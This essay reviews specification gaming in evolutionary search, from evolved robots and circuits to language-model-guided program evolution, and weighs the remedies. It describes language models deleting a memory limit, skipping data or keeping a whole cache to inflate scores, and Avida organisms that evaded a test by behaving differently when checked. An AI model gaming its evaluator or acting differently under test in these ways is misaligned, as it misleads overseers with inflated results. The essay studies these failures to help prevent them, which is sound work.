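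In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He wanted a quick, smooth stop, and the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected to wait many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force that would have been disastrous on a real carrier, but its value was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

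How large does a fault need to be before it matters? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a limit for worlds with finitely many states and actions. Let $\delta$ be the most by which the simulator and reality can disagree about the probability of any outcome after a single action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. If a policy plans about $H$ steps ahead, the two worlds can't both prefer opposite policies by more than roughly

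$$\varepsilon = \delta H^2.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and $H = 10$, the disagreement is at most 0.1 out of a possible total of 10. With $H = 100$, it is at most 10 out of a possible 100. A tiny error can therefore matter much more in a long test, as it did for the twitching swimmers, though the actual disagreement may be much smaller than these limits.

The Atari game *Q\*bert* is a harder case to classify. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a neural network to play it, using the game's own score as the measure of fitness. The network found two bugs. In the first, it lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and earned points for the kill without losing a life, so it could repeat the move indefinitely. In the second, it finished the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly, but the next level never started.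 The second bug raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

The bugs here are part of the real game, not errors in simulating something else. Whether exploiting them counts as gaming depends on why the researchers use Atari games. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the aim is to see whether an algorithm can maximise a given score, exploiting a loophole is a legitimate way to do it. But if the aim is to learn which algorithm is better at playing games, a million points from blinking platforms is a very misleading result.

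The line between a bad measure and a faulty world isn't sharp either. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so they treat a simulator bug as another of the designer's false assumptions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* similarly proves that any exploitable pair of worlds gives rise to a hackable pair of rewards, although the reverse doesn't hold. I still find the distinction useful because it shows what to repair. Sims stopped his creatures falling over by changing when he started measuring, but changing the timing wouldn't have fixed the physics of his water.

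### Surprises that served the purpose

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors. They wanted robots that drive toward a light and were curious whether evolution would produce the textbook design, in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers by small corrections. Robots that reached the light did evolve, but some reversed into it and others spun toward it in lopsided circles.

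Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook design couldn't correct itself fast enough, even though it looks like a waste of effort. It also tolerated differences between individual robots better and got stuck in corners less often. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible genomes produced spinning, while only a tiny share produced the textbook design, which needed a delicate balance. Falling over beat walking in Sims's simulation for the same reason. But an easily reached solution isn't necessarily a bad one, since spinning did what the researchers wanted better than the design they had in mind.

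The step-counting organism is a more mixed success. Grabowski and colleagues used nutrient trails in Avida to study how organisms evolve to use memory, with much the same scoring as in the experiments on associative learning. An organism could sense the end of a trail only by stepping past it, so the researchers thought the best possible result was to follow the whole trail and take one step too many.

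One of 50 populations evolved an organism that made no wrong steps on trails with right turns. It counted its steps, and after 127 it left its counting loop and went back along the trail. Going back did not lower its score, because repeat visits to a cell did not affect it. The two right-turn trails that its ancestors had met differed in length by one cell, but both had 127 steps after the third turn.

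It stored this number in an odd way, as the position of one instruction in its genome. That instruction was inside a loop and read its own position, and the loop ended when a counter that started at 1 reached that value. Around generation 9,625, a mutation inserted an extra instruction earlier in the genome. This pushed the position-reading instruction to site 128, and the lineage could suddenly handle right-turn trails.

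Did it serve the purpose? On the trails where it evolved, yes. But Grabowski and colleagues also tested it on trails it had never met:

- When they extended a familiar right-turn trail, it turned back before the end.
- On a longer, unfamiliar right-turn trail, it walked the whole way but never reproduced.
- On an unfamiliar left-turn trail, it turned the wrong way at the first bend and then stopped.

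This solution is a failure if the goal was a general trail-follower, even though its score is the same whatever the goal. As an example of memory, it is a partial success, because the organism keeps a running count but inherits the number it counts to.

Adrian Thompson's circuit raises the same difficulty in hardware. To get a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, he evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip and tested them on the chip itself. After 5,000 generations he had a perfect solution, but it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, performance got worse, because those parts had been affecting the rest through some subtle electromagnetic coupling.

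Thompson's circuits ran on real hardware, so no simulator was at fault. He never tested them in a warmer room or on another chip during selection, so a circuit that would fail there was not penalized. In the terms of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the laboratory was a faulty model of the conditions elsewhere.

Lehman and colleagues list Thompson's circuit among the solutions that exceeded expectations, but Skalse and colleagues give a similar circuit as an example of reward hacking. That circuit was supposed to generate an oscillating signal and instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Both circuits used a feature of the laboratory that their designers hadn't thought about, and I doubt there is any deep difference between them. Thompson's circuit did at least tell its input signals apart, but it would have been no more useful to an engineer who wanted to manufacture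 a thousand copies.

### Elbow-walking and a forced gripper

Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to search for fast gaits that a six-legged robot could use if it were damaged. They sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. One category required all six feet to stay off the ground all the time, and the team assumed that no gait could fill it. A simulated robot filled it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

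If the goal was to collect varied gaits, walking on the elbows is an excellent addition, because a robot with six damaged feet could use it. But if somebody had chosen "no foot contact" as a convenient way to measure "moves without using its legs", the robot would be gaming that measure, because elbows are part of the legs.

Skalse and colleagues' definition gives a clear answer only after somebody has picked the true reward. If the true reward is speed with the feet off the ground, the proxy matches it and there is nothing to hack. If the true reward is speed without using the legs, a robot that slowly wriggles along on its back should beat the elbow-walker, but the proxy ranks the elbow-walker higher, so the proxy can be hacked.

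The robot also may not have kept its feet off the ground for the whole test. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second so that the starting position wouldn't affect the measurement, and the robot used that time to flip over. Sims had also left the start of the test out of the score, to stop his creatures from benefiting from a fall, so a grace period that closes one loophole can open another.

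In the second case, researchers used MAP-Elites to find controllers for a robot arm that moved a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. In a follow-up, they disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to push the box about clumsily. Instead, controllers evolved that hit the box in just the right way to force the fingers open. The gripper then held the box firmly, and the arm could carry it.

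This solution is ideal for an engineer who wants a robot to cope with a broken gripper, but it ruins the experiment for a researcher who disabled the gripper to see what an arm can do without grasping. Lehman and colleagues describe it as undermining the experimenters' intent, so the team's purpose seems closer to the researcher's. The problem was the restriction the team relied on, which turned out not to limit the arm very much, rather than the score.

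An experiment can at least settle whether a real gripper's fingers would give way under the same blow. If they wouldn't, the solution belongs with the physics errors, regardless of what anyone wanted.

A similar story from 1996 is easier to judge. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a robot arm to a target in mid-air, and after a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by slowly turning its elbow away and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. The researchers wanted the arm to reach the target, and they can't have intended it to do so without the main motor, because they didn't know the motor was off.

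A practical test is to show the designer the solution and ask whether they would change the measure to exclude it. Sims and Krcah did change theirs. The answer isn't always reliable, because people who see something clever may decide they wanted it all along. It's safer to write down checks beforehand and keep them out of the score, such as running the solution on a few unfamiliar trails or a second chip.

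### What the anecdotes cannot show

None of this shows how often evolution games its measures. The organisers sent a call for stories to mailing lists on digital evolution and chose what the 2018 version by Lehman and colleagues calls a "greatest hits" collection from over 90 submissions. They published 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Nobody counted the projects where nothing odd happened, so the 32 anecdotes could have come from a hundred projects or from tens of thousands.

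Lehman and colleagues say that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for. That impression deserves some weight because they have long experience. But the number of stories of each type can't confirm it, because the organisers chose the stories first and sorted them into categories afterwards. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to find out how common surprises are.

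The way these cases were selected could bias our impression in either direction. People are more likely to remember and send in a funny failure than a dull one, which makes gaming look more common and more spectacular than it is. But researchers usually fix the problem and publish only the final experiment, so many cases never appear in the literature.

Cases that nobody noticed are missing too, and they may matter most. Krcah's pole creatures scored suspiciously high, and Feldt's braking software succeeded suspiciously early. But a loophole that raised the score by 10% after a thousand generations would look like ordinary progress.

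Skalse and colleagues mention one study that does give the number of cases tested as well as the number that failed. In 2022 Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards for nine settings in which agents learn from reward, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of them. They built those proxies by hand to study the problem, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often reward hacking occurs when people are trying to write a good measure.

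## Whether richer environments bring more gaming

If evolution needs varied rewards and a varied world to get very far, the same richness might also give it more ways to score without doing what anyone wanted. The worry has three premises:

1. A richer environment offers more ways to score.
2. Many of the extra ways miss the designer's purpose.
3. Selection keeps whichever way it reaches first, and easy tricks tend to come first.

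"Richer" can mean several things. A researcher can add variety to the world, with more kinds of terrain or more test cases. They can give candidates more freedom of action, with more objects to move or more code to rewrite. They can also make the evaluator more or less strict about what earns a score. A robot that has to cross fifty kinds of floor instead of one has no more freedom of action, and if falling over earns a good score, it can still score well that way on every floor.

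### A race between solutions and loopholes

Suppose a search comes across genuine solutions at an average rate of $a$ per generation and loopholes at a rate of $b$. The probability that it finds a loophole first is

$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If evolution finds loopholes and solutions at equal rates, the probability that it finds a loophole first is one half. An environment that makes both ten times easier to find speeds up the search but leaves the probability at one half. If it makes only the loopholes ten times easier to find, the probability rises to 91%. If it closes nine out of ten loopholes and leaves the solutions alone, the probability falls to 9%.

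So a richer environment can offer more ways to score, many of them useless, without making gaming more likely. Gaming becomes more likely only if richness adds loopholes faster than it adds real solutions. Lehman and colleagues note that loopholes are often easier to reach than real solutions, as with Sims's falling creatures, but we can't infer from this whether a richer environment raises or lowers the ratio of loopholes to solutions.

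Selection also doesn't always keep the first strategy it finds. On Avida's nutrient trails, learning scored higher than error recovery, so learning could still replace it if it appeared. A loophole that scores higher than any genuine solution can is much harder to remove.

### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

The best-known case in which useful behaviour and physics exploits appeared together involves agents that learned rather than evolved. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if any was seen, while the seekers got the opposite score. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

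The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. Later, the seekers began to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when standing on something, and the box moved with them. Baker's team also saw hiders force ramps out through the arena's walls, and seekers launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle.

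The shelters, ramp use and box-riding were possible only because the environment had objects that agents could move, so the experiment supports the premise that more freedom brings more ways to score. It gives much less support to the idea that agents find loopholes before intended strategies, because they built shelters and used ramps before they rode boxes. Box-riding also helped the seekers find the hiders, so it counts as gaming only if the purpose included realistic physics.

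The arena's layout varied from game to game, but this was no protection. A fault in the physics works in every layout.

### Full rewrites and limited edits

Better evidence for the worry comes from searches where a language model changes programs. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) covers ten problems in computer systems, such as scheduling jobs and routing data. The model could either make limited edits to marked parts of a program or rewrite the whole file. The paper reports that full rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and harder to spot.

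One program had to place AI models on graphics processors without exceeding a memory limit. The language model could edit the whole file, and it deleted the limit. The program then ignored the resulting error and kept running. The researchers could have protected the limit by restricting which parts of the file the model could edit. Another program, meant to find cheap routes for copying data between clouds, cut the cost by 90% by not copying some of the data.

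Cheng and colleagues give no rates for either kind of edit, so we don't know how large the difference is. A difference makes sense, though, because a full rewrite lets the model change the rules of the task, which a genuine solution rarely needs to do. This freedom adds many loopholes and few solutions, whereas the boxes in hide-and-seek added many of both.

The same paper also has evidence that variety reduces gaming. One task was to run jobs on cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at any time. When the evaluator used only one pattern of availability, the evolved programs did worse on patterns they had not been tested on. Including varied patterns in the evaluator reduced this problem.

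### Alternating food and poison

Lehman and colleagues' collection includes a simpler example of this from Kai Olav Ellefsen, who wanted to evolve neural networks that learn which items are food and which are poison. His simulation alternated food and poison, so networks evolved that ate every second item and learned nothing. That strategy stopped working when he put the items in random order.

Here a poorer environment caused the gaming, and a more varied one stopped it. In terms of the race, variety reduced $b$. The step-counting organism and Thompson's circuit had similar weaknesses. Such tricks work only while some condition stays constant.

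Other tricks don't depend on anything staying constant. The evolved sorting program that returned an empty list would pass any number of extra tests. More varied inputs wouldn't expose it, but a stricter evaluator would.

A bare world can also hide a problem without preventing it. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that robots are usually evolved in simulations containing little more than walls and the objects needed for the task, so there is nothing for them to damage. A robot that takes the shortest route to its destination may look perfect in such a world and then knock over an expensive vase in a real office. Lehman calls this a negative side effect and distinguishes it from reward hacking, since the robot does reach its destination.

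He suggests that simulations may have to include more things that can go wrong, so that agents can learn to avoid them. This would make the simulated world richer and probably increase the number of bad outcomes researchers see. Many of those would have happened anyway after the robot left the simulation.

### The price of partial credit

Researchers often loosen an evaluator deliberately, because a very strict one gives a sparse reward. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. One mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a geometric figure with as few flat cuts as possible. The search found easy solutions and then stalled, because it had no signal of whether it was getting closer to a better one.

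The obvious fix was to give partial credit for slicing most of the edges. The mathematician objected that in this kind of problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". Partial credit might then lead the search to near misses that don't help it find a full solution. As a compromise, a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing missed edges during the search but penalising them heavily.

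Penalties can themselves be gamed. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the search may find programs that score higher by breaking a constraint. If a violation adds 40 points to the score and the penalty subtracts 10, the best programs will violate the constraint until the penalty is raised above 40. A designer who doesn't know how much a violation could add to the score has to guess how large to make the penalty.

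Adding partial rewards may be the hardest way to enrich an environment safely, because each one is another measure that a population can score well on without serving the intended purpose. Leaving them out avoids this kind of gaming, but the population may then never make any progress.

### How one inflated score takes over

A single loophole can do a lot of damage because of how these searches choose parents. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used a common arrangement with five "islands", which are small populations that mostly evolve separately. Each island holds up to five programs. Takeover would go roughly like this:

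1. A program exploits a fault in the evaluator and scores higher than any genuine solution.
2. The search takes 70% of its parents from the top 20% of programs. On an island of five, the top 20% is one program, so the exploiting program becomes the parent of about 70% of the new ones.
3. Offspring that inherit the trick also get enormous scores and push the others out.
4. After every 50 new programs, the islands copy their best programs to their neighbours, and the trick spreads.

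Once all the survivors have inflated scores, real quality no longer has much effect on which of them reproduce.

Ishibashi and colleagues' task was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of 2.6358. In runs without a check for exploits, the stronger of two language models produced invalid scores above ten billion. In other runs, a second AI agent read each program and removed it from the pool of parents if it exploited the scoring.

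| Model writing the programs | Could consult past attempts | Programs removed as exploits | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Yes | 16.6% | 2.6311 | 2.6360 |
| Stronger | No | 7.8% | 2.6360 | 2.6360 |
| Weaker | Yes | 0% | 2.6123 | 2.6360 |
| Weaker | No | 0% | 2.6272 | 2.6359 |

The stronger model did at least as well without the check as with it, once the researchers had discarded the impossible scores. The scores therefore don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that the check improved that model's results. Perhaps the runs without the check found their best genuine program before an exploit took over, or perhaps the 30% of parents from outside the top group were enough. With two runs per condition, it's hard to say more.

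The difference between the models is more convincing. If the weaker model had produced exploits at a rate of 7.8%, at least one would almost certainly have appeared among the roughly 100 programs it wrote in each run, but none did. However, offspring inherit exploits, so exploits tend to occur in clusters, and the comparison covers only one task and two models.

Inflated scores harmed an effort to evolve cache policies. When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a memory called the KV cache. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved rules for discarding most of this memory while losing as little accuracy as possible. Two of their searches produced programs that scored 95.6, close to the 95.7 for keeping everything, because neither program discarded anything. When corrected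 to discard the required amount, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

In a later, much longer search, the best program at round 1,073 scored within about half a point of the best policy the team had found by other means. By round 1,264, a program that kept the whole cache had replaced it at the top, and the search did not retain the earlier, genuine solution. This is the takeover that Ishibashi and colleagues feared, although it comes from a single run because two others stalled.

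The model that wrote these programs was fairly small, and it had made an ordinary mistake, leaving one short step out of a line of code. A stronger model may find more exploits, but selection can also turn a bug like this into one.

### What the remedies catch

Finding loopholes before the search starts saves the most effort. Bäuerle and colleagues gave their mathematicians an AI critic that checked each planned experiment against a list of known exploits, and a way to try out the evaluator first. The critic caught many common problems, but new ones still appeared during the runs, including a program that redefined what the length of a list meant. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues describe the evidence for their tools as limited because they had no comparison group.

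Many of the mathematicians ended up running short searches, looking at what went wrong, and restarting with a better evaluator. This finds loopholes best when they are easy to reach, because an exploit that takes three days to evolve won't appear in a short trial.

Google Cloud advises users to test the winning programs on held-out data, which the search has never used. This should expose Ellefsen's networks or a program that has memorised the answers, but not the cache policies. They scored 95.6 on the full benchmark too, because keeping everything gives accurate answers on any text. Held-out tests add variety, so, like variety in the world, they don't expose gaming that works on any input.

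Restricting edits limits the search's freedom. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when a search needs to try very different designs. These restrictions need to be enforced. Poudel and colleagues marked the code that selects which tokens to keep as off-limits, but the marks were neither enforced by the software nor communicated to the model. Google Cloud suggests comparing the protected code with the original after every change.

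Even an enforced restriction leaves many ways to game the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can't modify its evaluation function, but its users still often encountered exploits. Cheng and colleagues describe a program that had to spread the parts of a large AI model evenly over many processors. It achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the parts. They fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every part, which made the evaluator stricter without ruling out any good program.

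Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, went further in this direction. They had an AI search for ways to speed up a program that trains a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy. The AI could rewrite any part of the program, but the evaluator ran it with its own training data, test data and formula for measuring errors, so changes to those had no effect. The search reduced the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, a record at the time.

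Great freedom of action is therefore compatible with genuine progress, at least when the evaluator controls everything that defines success. Jin and colleagues had no unprotected runs to compare with, so they can't say how many exploits the protection prevented. But the protection also ruled out any real improvement to the error formula.

Poudel and colleagues solved their problem in a similar way. Their evaluator now checks how many tokens a program keeps, and if the number is wrong, it treats the output as invalid instead of giving it a low or high score. The check is very simple, but they only realised it was missing after seeing an implausibly good score.

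An agent that reads every program, as in Ishibashi and colleagues' system, can catch exploits that nobody foresaw, but it has to catch nearly all of them. Their stronger model produced an average of 92 flagged exploits per run when it could consult past attempts. If a checker missed one in 20, four or five would get through, and one could be enough to take over the search. Checking also uses some of the budget. The weaker model never produced an exploit, and its scores were lower with the checker than without it.

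### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Any check that removes candidates also selects for candidates that pass the check. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria learned this in Avida. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

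Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no improvement and the system did not kill them. In the main environment, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than ever.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed their speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test, and if it survived, it could still benefit from them afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and removing any organism that was outcompeting its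 ancestors.

The test in Avida supplied a recognisable signal, and mutants that responded to it in the right way survived more often, without any intent to deceive. Randomising the test removed the signal, just as randomising removed the pattern in Ellefsen's food and poison, but organisms could still pass by luck. The final fix measured the behaviour Ofria cared about where it occurred, instead of in a separate test.

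### Two models of selection for deception

Two mathematical models from April 2026 ask when selection would favour deception in AI systems. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, imagines AI programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each program gets. That share is the program's fitness. In one version, it is the sum of two parts,

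$$f = f_C + f_D,$$

where $f_C$ comes from genuine capability and $f_D$ from deceiving the people who evaluate the program.

Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes more copies of itself. Locked copies preserve whatever the population has achieved. Under these conditions, he proves that average fitness approaches the highest value the population can reach. If capability can contribute up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 3, that value is 13. A program can reach 13 only by having the maximum of both, so selection drives both up.

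The conclusion follows rather directly from the assumptions. A program can have any amount of capability with any amount of deception, and its successors inherit the two independently, so deception raises its score without reducing its capability. If every point gained by deception instead reduced capability by two points, the fittest program would have no deception. A large enough penalty for getting caught would have a similar effect, provided that evaluators caught deception often enough. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on how much a program loses by deceiving, which the model doesn't cover.

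Harris suggests basing rewards on performance in objective tasks instead of on human judgement. He says this would remove only the selection for deceiving human evaluators, and that reward hacking could continue. Ofria's organisms evaded a fully automatic test, which shows that gaming can happen without human evaluators.

The other model is a simulation. In Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, each AI model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. One is how good it looks on an alignment test, and the other is how much good it really does. Models that look better on the test leave more descendants. A belief is deceptive if it looks good and does harm. If the two numbers have correlation $\rho$ and average zero, the share of beliefs that start out deceptive is

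$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

This gives 25% when the test is uninformative and about 10% when $\rho = 0.8$. Selection on an uninformative test raised the share from 25% to about 35%, because it removed beliefs that looked bad and kept harmful ones that looked good. With a perfect test, the share was zero.

Eicher then tried several ways to improve the testing. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and it reduced the models' true value. An evaluator that got better at telling good beliefs from bad ones over time reduced the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points, but the models' fitness also fell. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by about 9 points and raised true value, while fitness stayed about the same. (The paper's conclusion says that fitness improved as well, but its own results show no significant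 change.)

Fitness in this model is only the score on the test, so a lower score from a better test isn't obviously bad for anyone except a developer who has to compete on scores. Eicher nonetheless treats the loss of fitness as a serious drawback. Mutation alone raised fitness considerably, which may be why combining the changes didn't lower it. Since Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, we can't tell how much each contributed.

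Neither model uses data from real AI systems, so we can't use them to estimate how likely deception is. In both, the cause of deception would be an evaluator that rewards looking good separately from being good. A richer world could make this problem worse by giving the evaluator more to track, or better by providing more situations in which the difference shows, but it doesn't create the problem by itself.

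### Diversity as a safeguard

The tendency to exploit loopholes can be useful when the goal is to find failures. Lehman suggests using a search that rewards variety to generate many different test situations for an AI system, which might reveal rare but important faults that a fixed set of tests would miss. Nguyen and colleagues (2015) had already evolved a wide range of patterns that an image-recognition network confidently misidentified.

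He also points to nature, where social animals and mutually dependent species have evolved ways to cooperate that limit the harm they do to each other. Animals have both curiosity and fear, which together let them explore without taking every risk. These examples show what selection can produce in a rich world, but they don't show that it reliably produces cooperation, because the same process also produced parasites.

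A diverse population might also protect genuine solutions from programs with inflated scores, if it separates programs by what they do. In MAP-Elites, a candidate competes only with others in its own cell, so an exploit in one cell should not displace programs in other cells. Poudel and colleagues' search used MAP-Elites on 12 islands and still lost its best genuine program. Its cells separated programs by length and by how different their code was. A program that exploits the evaluator by changing one line looks nearly the same as a genuine one on both measures, so it could easily land in the same cell and replace it. Cells based on the share of the cache that each program kept would have separated the two.

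Keeping populations completely separate is cruder but more dependable. If an exploit takes over a search half the time, and eight searches run without exchanging programs, at least one will stay clean more than 99% of the time. The researcher then has to work out which searches are clean, and the highest-scoring one is probably not among them.
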